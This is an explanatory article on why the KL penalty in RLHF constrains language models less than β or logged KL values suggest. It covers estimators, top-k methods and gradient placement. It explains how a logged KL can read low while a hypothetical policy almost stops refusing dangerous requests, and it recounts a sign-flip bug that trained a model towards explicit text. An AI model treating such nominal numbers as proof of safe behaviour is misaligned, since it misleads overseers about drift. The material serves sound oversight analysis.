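# Why the KL penalty in RLHF can constrain a language model less than its number suggests

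## What the KL penalty is and what it is meant to guarantee

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its answers instead of on text to imitate. Developers use it to turn a model that continues a passage into one that follows instructions. Training raises the probability of answers that score well, and most versions also penalize the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

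A small KL in a training log, or a large KL multiplier in a configuration file, is sometimes evidence that the trained model still behaves much like the original. But for several reasons, the penalty can constrain the model less than either number suggests. Explaining these reasons takes some mathematics, most of it short.

### The training objective

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers with supervised learning. Labellers then ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people would probably prefer. Finally,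 the fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method. The model samples a response, and the update makes the tokens in that response more probable if its score is above a baseline and less probable if it is below. For mathematics and coding, a verifier often replaces the reward model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting, where a program extracts the final answer and checks it against the known solution.

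Both settings share one objective. Write x for a prompt, y for a response and π for the policy, which is the language model in training seen as a probability distribution over responses. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model that π pays for leaving. It is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes. Training tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

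where r is the reward, the expectation runs over training prompts and over responses sampled from π, and β, the KL coefficient, sets the weight of the penalty against the reward. PPO has a separate mechanism that discourages any single update from moving the policy far from its immediately preceding version. That anchor travels with the policy, so it does not bound the total distance from π_ref.

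### KL in nats, and its two directions

For one prompt, the divergence in the objective is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

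Suppose a prompt allows two answers, yes and no, and the reference policy gives each half the time. If training raises "yes" to 60%, the KL is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020 nats. If it raises "yes" to 100%, the KL is ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

Swapping the two models gives KL(π_ref‖π), which is still about 0.020 in the 60% case but infinite in the 100% case, because the policy assigns no probability to an answer the reference still gives. The RLHF objective uses the original direction, KL(π‖π_ref), so it heavily penalizes a policy for producing what the reference almost never would, but only lightly for no longer producing something the reference did. For example, a policy can drop half of the reference's probability mass with a KL of 0.69 nats.

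Authors use different names for the two directions of KL. Shah and colleagues call KL(π‖π_ref) the "reverse" KL, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls it the "forward KL". Calling KL(π‖π_ref) the policy-to-reference KL and KL(π_ref‖π) the reference-to-policy KL avoids this conflict.

A response is a string of tokens, and a model's probability for the whole string is the product of its next-token probabilities. The log ratio for the response is therefore the sum of the log ratios at its tokens. Averaging over the policy's own responses gives the chain rule:

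KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[Σ_t KL_t]

Here KL_t is the divergence between the two next-token distributions after the first t − 1 tokens of y. The left side is the sequence-level KL, and each KL_t is a token-level KL. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand-token response, so a KL figure means little unless you know whether it is a sum over the response or a mean per token.

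Training code estimates the sequence-level sum from sampled responses, using formulas known as k1, k2 and k3, because computing it exactly is impractical. A single KL_t takes one pass over the vocabulary, but the expectation runs over every possible response. With the 50,257-token vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2, there are more than 10^112 possible responses of 24 tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which training applies the penalty at each token and the reward model's score once, at the end of the response.

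### The policy that the objective favours

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives step by step. Fix a prompt and let π be any distribution over responses. Because the KL is itself an expectation under π, the two terms combine:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = −β · E_π[log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)))]

The product π_ref · exp(r/β) need not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), turns it into a probability distribution:

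π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting this back leaves β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π_opt). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_opt.

Ideal RLHF multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A very large β keeps the policy close to the reference. As β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the responses with the highest reward.

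Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-reward sequence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They interpret π_opt, the optimal policy with the penalty, as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They argue that the penalty preserves fluency and diversity because it makes the target of training a distribution over text rather than a single sequence.

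The formula also shows that the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, β must also be multiplied by ten to keep π_opt the same. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) normalised their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference policy. With that normalisation and a β of 0.1, a reward gap of one standard deviation between two outputs can multiply the odds of the better one relative to the other by about 22,000, so the constraint is much looser than 0.1 suggests. The penalty completely excludes only outputs with a reference probability of exactly zero. Language models rarely assign a probability of zero, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, though the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small.

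Training only approaches π_opt. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a known reward function, so they could estimate the optimal policy's reward by drawing many samples from the reference and reweighting them. After two million training episodes, their policies earned much less than the optimal reward, and longer training closed most of the gap. The KL at the end of a run therefore depends on both β and when the run stops.

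### A penalty is not a budget

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes β as setting the penalty for each unit of movement away from the reference. It does not fix how far the model moves. In the earlier yes-or-no example with β at 1, if "yes" earns one unit more reward than "no", π_opt answers "yes" 73% of the time, at a KL of 0.11 nats. If "yes" earns two units more, π_opt answers "yes" 88% of the time and the KL is 0.33 nats, about three times as large with the same β.

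Under a penalty, β stays fixed and the KL can grow as large as the reward justifies. Under a budget, the developer caps the KL or sets a target for it, and the penalty weight has to adjust. For a budget tight enough to bind, there is generally some penalty weight that gives the same optimum. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a lemma of this kind for the KL on one marginal distribution of the policy, the mix of perspectives in its answers, rather than on the whole policy. If the optimum without a budget already fits within it, the matching weight is zero. But the matching weight depends on the rewards, so a developer can't work out the budget from β in advance.

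Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target KL instead of a fixed β. A controller raised β when the measured KL was above the target and lowered β when it was below, by at most 2% per step. The target was 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations of a passage and 10 nats for cheerful ones. A target is still weaker than a cap, because the controller adjusts the average KL and doesn't limit the KL on individual prompts.

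Some evidence suggests that how far the policy moves from its starting point matters more than whether a KL penalty or a fixed KL budget limits it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured reward as a function of KL from the initial policy, with a fixed "gold" reward model standing in for human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result as a gold score that rises roughly with the square root of the KL and then declines. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward (the score that training maximises) at a given KL, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that KL. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes from this that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the KL reaches a threshold. The measurements come from one synthetic set-up, in which the penalty limited how far the policy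 moved but did not steer it towards better changes.

### Why developers added the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a given style, gave several practical reasons for the KL term. It was meant to encourage variety and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. It was also part of the task definition, because they asked labellers to judge style alone and relied on the KL term for coherence and staying on topic. In their samples from a run without the penalty, two continuations of the same passage open with the same ungrammatical string of repeated words.

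Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, repeated two of these reasons for a model that summarised Reddit posts. The penalty was meant to deter collapse onto a single mode and to keep outputs similar to those the reward model had seen in training. They also trained policies at a range of KL coefficients against an early version of their reward model and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues added a per-token KL penalty to InstructGPT training "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Shah and colleagues (2025) listed the problems the penalty is meant to prevent as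 language drift, over-optimisation of the reward, and catastrophic forgetting, meaning the loss of skills the model already had.

None of these purposes is a limit on harmful behaviour, as an accident at OpenAI showed. Ziegler and colleagues report that a code change flipped the sign of the reward. Normally that would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the penalty still kept the text natural, as intended, while the model was trained towards negative sentiment. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, which the flipped reward turned into high ones. While the researchers slept, the model soon came to write only explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

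InstructGPT is a milder case. Ouyang and colleagues found that a KL penalty on customers' prompts did not stop the model's performance from falling below GPT-3's on several public benchmarks, including reading-comprehension tests and French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced the losses by adding a separate term to the objective that rewarded the model for predicting its original pretraining text. Because they compared the model with GPT-3 rather than with the fine-tuned reference policy, some of the loss may predate the reinforcement learning.

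### What a true KL would buy

A KL does carry a real guarantee when its value is small and correct. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, every event A satisfies

|π(A) − π_ref(A)| ≤ √(KL(π‖π_ref)/2)

An event here is any set of responses to the prompt, such as those that contain a working exploit, those that flatter the user, or those longer than 200 words. At 0.02 nats the right side is √0.01, or 0.1, so no event's probability can change by more than 10 percentage points. The yes-or-no example is almost exactly at this limit, since its move from 50% to 60% corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.020 nats. The inequality is attractive for safety because it covers behaviours that nobody thought to test for.

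This bound is useful only when the KL is small. At 2 nats it allows an event's probability to change by 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out, and Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 and 10 nats on continuations only 24 tokens long. To guarantee a change of at most 10 percentage points, the bound needs a KL of 0.02 nats or less, which for a thousand-token response means an average of at most 0.00002 nats per token. Even 10 percentage points is a large increase for an event that used to happen once in a million responses. A sharper bound exists for rare events, but it is less reassuring than one might hope.

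Averaging over prompts weakens the guarantee further. If the KL averages 0.02 nats over a set of prompts, an event's probability changes by at most 10 percentage points on average, but it can change much more on a single prompt. For example, the KL could be zero on 99 prompts and 2 nats on the hundredth, where Pinsker's inequality gives only the trivial bound of 100 percentage points.

### Four quantities that people call "the KL"

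A report that a model "had a KL of" some value, or that training used "a strong KL", may mean any of the following.

| Quantity | What it is | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient (β) | The weight of the penalty, from the configuration | How far the policy moves at that price |
| Logged KL | An estimate from sampled tokens, from the training log | Whether the estimate matches the true divergence |
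| True KL on training prompts | The exact sequence-level KL(π‖π_ref), averaged over the prompts used in training | What happens on other prompts |
| KL in use | The same divergence on the prompts that people send after release | Which responses account for the change |

Pinsker's inequality applies to the two true divergences, each only for its own prompts. Developers usually have only β, to which the inequality does not apply, and the logged KL estimate, to which it applies only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

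The prompts used in training can differ widely from those a model receives in use. Ouyang and colleagues took their reinforcement-learning prompts from people trying out earlier models in OpenAI's Playground, a web interface, and left out data from customers who used the models in production. Over 96% of their dataset was in English. Even a perfect measurement of the KL divergence on these prompts would not bound the divergence on prompts to a Korean medical chatbot.

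The nominal constraint is the number set in the configuration or recorded in the training log, such as β, a KL target, or the logged KL. The effective constraint is how closely training actually holds the policy to the original model on the prompts and outputs that matter. A loose effective constraint becomes a problem when a developer relies on the nominal constraint as if it were the effective one. It is not a fault in itself, because RLHF is meant to change the model, and some of the changes make it safer.

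## How the KL is estimated from sampled tokens

The KL in a training log is an estimate from a limited number of sampled responses, because summing over all possible responses is infeasible. Adding up the token-level KLs along each sampled response gives the correct total on average, by the chain rule.

Computing even the token-level KLs exactly takes a lot of memory, because each one needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary under both models. The Qwen3 models trained in *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) have a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens. At two bytes per number, storing both distributions takes about 600 megabytes for a thousand-token response and 19 gigabytes for a 32,000-token response. Training code therefore usually keeps only the probability that each model gives to the token the policy sampled at each position, and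 estimates the KL from those two numbers.

### Three estimators built from one ratio

For a token sampled from the policy, let r = π_ref/π be the reference policy's probability for that token divided by the policy's. A blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators:

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)²/2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

An estimator is unbiased if its expected value equals the true KL. k1 is unbiased by definition, since the KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's samples. k3 adds the term r − 1, whose average is zero:

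E_π[r] = Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1

So k3 is unbiased too, provided the policy gives some probability to every token the reference model could produce. The extra term is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that cancels part of the noise. It also keeps k3 from going negative, because log r is never larger than r − 1.

k2 is biased. Write u for log r. Because the average of e^u is 1, expanding the exponential gives

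KL = −E[u] = E[u²]/2 + E[u³]/6 + …

k2 keeps only the first term on the right. The rest is small when the two models are close and grows as they separate.

The earlier yes-or-no example illustrates all three. The reference answers "yes" half the time, the policy answers "yes" 60% of the time, and the true KL is 0.0201 nats.

| Estimator | Value when the sample is "yes" | Value when the sample is "no" | Average | Standard deviation |
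|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.0201 | 0.199 |
| k2 | 0.0166 | 0.0249 | 0.0199 | 0.0041 |
| k3 | 0.0157 | 0.0269 | 0.0201 | 0.0055 |

The true KL cannot be negative, but k1 is negative for every "no". A logged KL can therefore be negative without a bug if the batch happened to contain many tokens that are more likely under the reference than under the policy.

Replacing negative values with zero makes the estimator biased, as Zhang (2026) notes in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. In the example, clipping each k1 value at zero raises the average from 0.020 to 0.109 nats, more than five times the true KL, so the policy looks further from the reference than it is. Clipping the average of a large batch adds less bias, because that average is rarely negative.

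### How much noise each estimator has

In the yes-or-no example, the standard deviation of k1 is about ten times the KL itself. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the KL takes about 9,700 samples with k1 and eight with k3. Shah and colleagues note that practitioners often prefer k3 for its lower variance.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. When the means were 0.1 apart, the true KL was 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of a single-sample estimate was 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.42 times for both k2 and k3, and k2's bias was only 0.2%. When the means were 1 apart, the true KL was 0.5 nats. The standard deviation was then 2 times the true KL for k1, 1.73 times for k2 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2 was 25% too high on average. He concluded that k3 appears to be strictly better than k2.

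k3's advantage over k1 disappears just beyond the range he tested. For two such distributions with means d apart, the KL is d²/2, the variance of k1 is d², and the variance of k3 is exp(d²) − 1 − d². k3 becomes noisier than k1 once the KL exceeds about 0.63 nats. At 2 nats, its standard deviation is 3.5 times as large.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compared the estimators on a choice among 100 options. They drew the reference's logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) from a standard normal distribution, then added a second random draw to each to get the policy's logits. They averaged each estimator over varying numbers of samples, measured its squared error against the exact KL, and repeated the simulation 100 times. With few samples, k2 and k3 both had smaller errors than k1. With many samples, k2's error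 stopped falling and ended above k1's, because k2 is biased and extra samples reduce only noise. k3 had a smaller error than k1 overall. The true KL in this setup is roughly 0.5 nats, about the same as in Schulman's second test, so the experiment does not cover the larger gaps at which k3 does worse.

### A refusal that disappears from the samples

A more serious problem with k3 arises when the policy has almost stopped doing something that the reference did often. The following example is hypothetical, with numbers chosen to isolate the problem. Faced with a dangerous request, the reference refuses half the time and complies half the time. After training, the policy refuses once in a million times. The true KL is

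0.999999 · ln(0.999999/0.5) + 0.000001 · ln(0.000001/0.5) ≈ 0.693 nats

When the policy complies, r is 0.5 and k3 is 0.5 − 1 + 0.693, or 0.193. When it refuses, r is 500,000 and k3 is about 499,986. Refusals happen once in a million samples, so they add 0.5 to the average. Adding the 0.193 from compliance gives the correct KL of 0.693, so k3 is unbiased here, as the proof shows.

But a developer would almost never see the correct value from k3. A batch of 1,000 responses to this request has a 99.9% chance of containing no refusals, in which case k3 averages 0.193, or 28% of the true KL. If the batch contains one refusal, that average jumps to about 500 nats, which looks like a numerical error. k1 averages 0.693 without a refusal and 0.679 with one. k2 averages about 0.240 in nearly every batch, and averaging over more batches doesn't bring it closer to the true KL.

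The low estimate also leads to a false guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, if the true KL were 0.193 nats, no event's probability could have changed by more than 31 percentage points, but the refusal rate has fallen by 50 points.

By definition, k3 minus k1 is r − 1, so their batch averages differ by the average of r minus one. If the policy almost never produces outputs that made up a share m of the reference's probability, the average of r in a typical batch is about 1 − m, and k3 underestimates the KL by about m nats. The relative error is largest when m is small. Suppose the policy stops producing outputs that made up 1% of the reference's probability and scales up everything else in proportion. The true KL is 0.01005 nats, but the k3 estimate is typically 0.00005, about 1/200 of the true value.

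Code that computes k3 already has r for every sampled token, so it takes little extra computation to check the average of r, which should be close to 1. An average of 0.5, as in the refusal example, means that the samples are missing half of the reference's probability. The check has to group positions sensibly, because an average over a whole batch can hide one unusual position among thousands of ordinary ones. It also cannot detect that the policy has made a rare output more likely if no response in the batch contains that output.

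k1 is often precise enough for logging. At the smaller of Schulman's two gaps, the average of k1 over 256,000 independent samples has a standard error of about 4% of the KL. Tokens within a response are not fully independent, so the average over a real batch of 256,000 tokens would be somewhat noisier.

### Errors measured on a language model

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compared the estimators on GPT-2. The reference model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews, and the policy was the same model after further training to write positive ones. The researchers sampled 4,000 continuations of each of 512 review openings. k1 averaged 6.76 nats per response and k3 averaged 6.28. For estimates that averaged one response per prompt over all the prompts, the standard deviation was 0.16 with k1 and 2.54 with k3, about 16 times as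 large.

The noise came from rare samples in which the policy wrote a negative review. The reference gave these reviews a high probability and the policy gave them a very low one, so r was enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing r, but missing some of these rare samples would also lower the average. The gap of 0.48 nats between k3 and k1 means that r averaged about 0.52 instead of 1, and the published figures don't show which explanation is right.

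They also derived the covariance between k1 and the control variate, which shows exactly when k3 helps:

Var(k3) = Var(k1) + Var(r) − 2 · [KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)]

k3 is less noisy than k1 only when the variance of r is smaller than twice the sum of the two KLs. In the refusal example, the variance of r is about 250,000 and twice the sum is about 14.

The GPT-2 result carries over only partly to training, because Amini and colleagues computed r for whole responses, while training libraries commonly apply k3 token by token. The ratio for a whole response is the product of many token-level ratios, so it could become far more extreme than the ratio for one token. PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, for example, returns a separate value for each token, and its documentation gives the approximation used in the library's loss for GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm. Token-level k3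 should usually be less noisy than these results suggest, though the refusal example also applies to a single token.

Amini and colleagues propose a different remedy, a Rao–Blackwellised estimator. By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, replacing a random quantity with its average, given what is already known, never increases the variance. Their estimator keeps the sampled response, but at each position it replaces the sampled token's log ratio with the exact KL over the whole vocabulary. It is unbiased and never negative. In the GPT-2 test it cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, a reduction that would take about twice as many samples with k1. In the refusal example it gives 0.693 every time, because the sum over the vocabulary includes the refusal whether or not the policy sampled it. The remaining noise comes from which responses the policy samples.

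The Rao–Blackwellised estimator also improved training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with it and 18 with the ordinary estimator, at KL coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1. They then selected the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. Of these, 76% came from the Rao–Blackwellised runs, as did 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. The task was sentiment in short film reviews, and the model was small by current standards.

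Researchers disagree about how demanding the full sum is to compute. Amini and colleagues argue that it doesn't change the order of the running time, because the policy already computes a score for every vocabulary token when it samples. Meng and colleagues count 151,646 terms per position instead of one, call the computation prohibitive, and left the full sum out of their experiments. Separating arithmetic from memory helps reconcile the two positions. The extra arithmetic is small compared with running the model, but storing two full distributions at every position of a long response takes substantial memory.

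### Summing over the most likely tokens

Several papers from 2026 compromise by computing the sum exactly for the k most likely tokens, often 16 or 32, and handling the remaining tokens, the tail, with less computation. Much of this work concerns on-policy distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher model on responses the student writes. The KL has the same form as in RLHF, with the student as the policy and the teacher as the reference.

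The simplest method discards the tail and rescales each model's top-k probabilities to sum to one. The estimate therefore misses any movement of probability into or out of the top k. In the refusal example, if the refusal is outside the policy's top k and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the estimate is zero.

Leaving out the rescaling can instead make the estimate negative. Suppose the top k tokens hold 99% of the reference's probability but only 90% of the policy's, in the same relative proportions. The partial sum is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.99), or −0.086 nats, while the true KL is at least 0.144 nats.

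Other methods merge the tail into a single imaginary token. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the result is never higher than the true KL, and Zhang derives the same gap:

KL_t − merged estimate = π(tail) · KL(π within the tail ‖ π_ref within the tail)

The merged estimate is correct for the lost refusal if the refusal is the only token in the tail, or if the tokens in the tail keep their relative proportions. It misses changes within the tail. For example, suppose both models assign 1% of their probability to the tail, but the reference spreads it evenly over 100,000 tokens and the policy over only 100 of them. If nothing else has changed, the merged estimate is zero, but the true KL at that position is 0.069 nats.

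A third approach samples from the tail. Meng and colleagues compute the top-k terms exactly and add a correction whenever the token in the response falls outside the top k. This needs at most k + 1 terms per position and gives an unbiased estimate of the KL gradient used in training. But the sampled token rarely falls in the tail, so the correction is noisy. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) instead draw a separate token from the tail at every position and weight it by the tail's total probability. They prove that this has lower variance. *ResOPD* (2026) combines merging and sampling by starting from the merged tail and adding a correction only when the sampled token falls in the tail.

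The choice of estimator can affect how well a model trains. Meng and colleagues distilled a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters into one with 4 billion and tested it on seven mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 40.7% with the sampled token alone, 40.7% with the rescaled top 16 tokens, and 45.1% with the tail correction. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 24.2%, 24.8% and 28.9%.

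Evidence on whether the tail matters is mixed. Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, using the reference-to-policy KL and a reference that followed the policy during training. Average accuracy was 34.8% with k3 and 42.3% with their top-32 estimator. Dropping the tail term from the top-32 estimator lowered accuracy only to 42.2%. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that removing a merged tail made performance worse, even though the tail contributed little to the total KL. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the tasks and tail terms differ. Both are task scores, so they show that the choice of estimator can affect training, but they do not measure how close an estimate is to the true KL.

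### Drawing auxiliary tokens

Zhang draws M extra tokens at random at each position, rather than choosing the most likely ones, and averages k1 over them. These tokens never become part of the response, so they need no further text generation and no reward. The average is unbiased for any M, and averaging 16 draws gives a quarter of the standard deviation of a single draw. As M grows, the estimate approaches the exact sum over the vocabulary, so the method falls between k1 and the Rao–Blackwellised estimator.

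Zhang designed the method for the copy of a model that generates responses and the copy whose weights are being updated, but the mathematics is the same for a policy and its reference. The samples must come from the first model in the KL, which in RLHF is the policy. A single estimate can still be negative, and a few samples will usually miss rare tokens. Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work.

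The table below compares the estimators on the refusal example, where the refusal is the only token outside the top k. Storage figures are per model and per position, and exclude token identifiers.

| Estimator | Probabilities stored | Average over many samples | Usual reading (true KL 0.693) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1 | Correct | 0.693 | Very noisy when the models are close |
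| k2 | 1 | Biased | 0.240 | Bias grows with the gap |
| k3 | 1 | Correct | 0.193 | Reads low when the policy drops common outputs |
| Rao–Blackwellised | Whole vocabulary | Correct | 0.693 | Memory |
| Top-k, rescaled | k | Biased | 0 | Ignores movement into or out of the top k |
| Top-k, merged tail | k | Correct or too low | 0.693 | Ignores changes within the tail |
| Top-k, sampled tail | k + 1 | Correct | 0.693 | Noise from rare tail tokens |
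| Auxiliary tokens | M + 1 | Correct | 0.693 | Noise when M is small |

### Nats per token and nats per response

Even an accurate KL estimate can mislead if it is a mean per token, because responses vary in length. If responses grow from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens during training while the logged mean stays at 0.01 nats per token, the sequence-level KL rises from 10 to 320 nats. Such lengths are realistic, as Meng and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens in their evaluations.

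The reported KL also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a batch contains one response of 100 tokens and one of 10,000, each with a total KL of 10 nats. The mean per response is 10 nats. Dividing the batch's total by its 10,100 tokens gives 0.002 nats per token, while averaging the two responses' per-token means gives 0.05. Meng and colleagues use the first per-token mean in their training objective, which gives long responses more weight. With PyTorch's function, the developer chooses how to average.

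A per-token mean can also hide one decisive change. If the policy from the refusal example differs from its reference only in the first token of a 1,000-token answer, the true KL is 0.693 nats, but the mean per token is 0.0007. The k3 estimate of that mean is usually 0.0002, which rounds to zero in a log with three decimal places.

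## When the training gradient does not enforce the stated KL

Training code can measure the policy-to-reference KL correctly and still fail to penalise it. The penalty affects weight updates through its gradient, the direction of weight change that raises the penalty fastest. Several common implementations compute the gradient of a different quantity. In one of them, the gradient is zero on average, so no value of the penalty coefficient β keeps the policy near the reference.

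### The missing half of the gradient

The KL is an average over responses that the policy itself writes, so a change to the weights affects it in two ways. It changes the estimate for each response, and it changes how often the policy writes that response. If K is the estimator and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, the product rule gives

∇E_π[K] = E_π[∇K] + E_π[K · ∇log π]

Tang and Munos call the first term the path-wise derivative and the second the score-function derivative.

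Training libraries compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which works backwards through the arithmetic that produced a number. It cannot differentiate through the random draw of a token, so the code treats the tokens of a finished response as fixed data. Adding K to the loss therefore gives only the path-wise term. Subtracting K from the reward as a constant gives only the score-function term, because the policy-gradient update multiplies every reward by ∇log π.

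Whether one term is enough depends on the estimator. Most cases follow from one identity:

E_π[∇log π] = Σ π · (∇π/π) = ∇Σ π = 0

Probabilities always sum to one, so pushing every sampled token equally hard has no effect on average.

### What each placement enforces

In the on-policy case, a single token is sampled from the policy that the update will change. As before, r is π_ref/π, the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's.

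When the k1 estimate, log π − log π_ref, is used as a loss term, the reference model drops out of the gradient because log π_ref doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. The remaining gradient, ∇log π, averages to zero over samples from the policy. Raising β from 0.1 to 100 therefore makes the noise from this term a thousand times larger without constraining the policy any more.

With k3 in the loss, the form that GRPO popularised, differentiation gives (1 − r) · ∇log π. The 1 averages out, and the rest is

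−E_π[r · ∇log π] = −E_{π_ref}[∇log π] = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

The update therefore penalises the reference-to-policy KL. The KL in either direction is zero only when the two models agree, so this penalty alone would still lead the policy back to the reference. Once a reward pulls the policy away from the reference, penalising one direction leads to a different final policy than penalising the other.

k2 in the loss gives log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π, and k1 in the reward gives the same expression. Its average is exactly the gradient of the policy-to-reference KL. So k2, the only biased estimator of the three, is also the only one with the right gradient in the loss.

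k3 in the reward gives the intended gradient minus the gradient of the reference-to-policy KL, as Shah and colleagues derive. The two nearly cancel when the models are close. When they are far apart, the result can push the policy further away. In the earlier refusal example, where the refusal rate had fallen from one half to one in a million, k3 is about 500,000 whenever the policy does refuse. Subtracting β times that from the reward punishes the refusal and makes it rarer still, whereas the intended penalty would make it more common.

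| Placement | Coefficient on ∇log π | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | 1 | Zero |
| k2 in the loss | log(π/π_ref) | Policy-to-reference KL, as intended |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − r | Reference-to-policy KL |
| k1 in the reward | log(π/π_ref) | Policy-to-reference KL, as intended |
| k3 in the reward | r − 1 − log r | Intended gradient minus that of the reference-to-policy KL |

Tang and Munos argue that the constraint from k3 in the loss is incidental. They consider the family of estimators k1 + λ(r − 1), where λ can be any number and λ = 1 gives k3. Each is an unbiased estimate of the policy-to-reference KL, because r − 1 averages to zero. But when one of these estimators is used in the loss, its average gradient is λ times the gradient of the reference-to-policy KL. Setting λ to 2 would double the penalty, and setting it to −1 would drive the policy away from the reference,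 yet the average logged KL would be correct in both cases.

So the whole constraint comes from a term that Schulman added to make the KL estimate less noisy. In the refusal example, the noise is lowest when λ is about 0.00003. A developer who chose λ to minimise the noise would make the penalty about 36,000 times weaker than with k3, even with β unchanged.

Tang and Munos call k3 in the loss a bug. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the direction of the KL as a design choice and derives correct losses for both directions. Penalising the reference-to-policy KL can be reasonable, but a developer who does so should not expect the optimum or the safety bounds of the other direction.

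### Why k3 in the loss barely penalises new behaviour

When a token's probability has barely changed, using k3 in the loss gives it nearly the same coefficient as the intended gradient does. The difference between the two coefficients grows as the probability changes more. A positive coefficient makes the token less likely, and a negative one makes it more likely.

| Reference probability | Policy probability | Intended coefficient | Coefficient with k3 in the loss |
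|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.000001 | 0.5 | 13.1 | Just under 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | −13.1 | About −500,000 |

In the middle row, training has raised a token's probability from one in a million to one half. The intended coefficient is ln(500,000), or about 13.1, and it would be larger if the token had started out rarer. With k3 in the loss, the coefficient is 1 − r, which never exceeds 1 because r is never negative.

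The bottom row shows the opposite problem. When a token is far less likely under the policy than under the reference, k3 in the loss produces a very large push to raise its probability, but only on the rare occasions when the policy samples it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model, describes the gradient weights on such tokens as unbounded and attributes noisy updates and unstable training to them.

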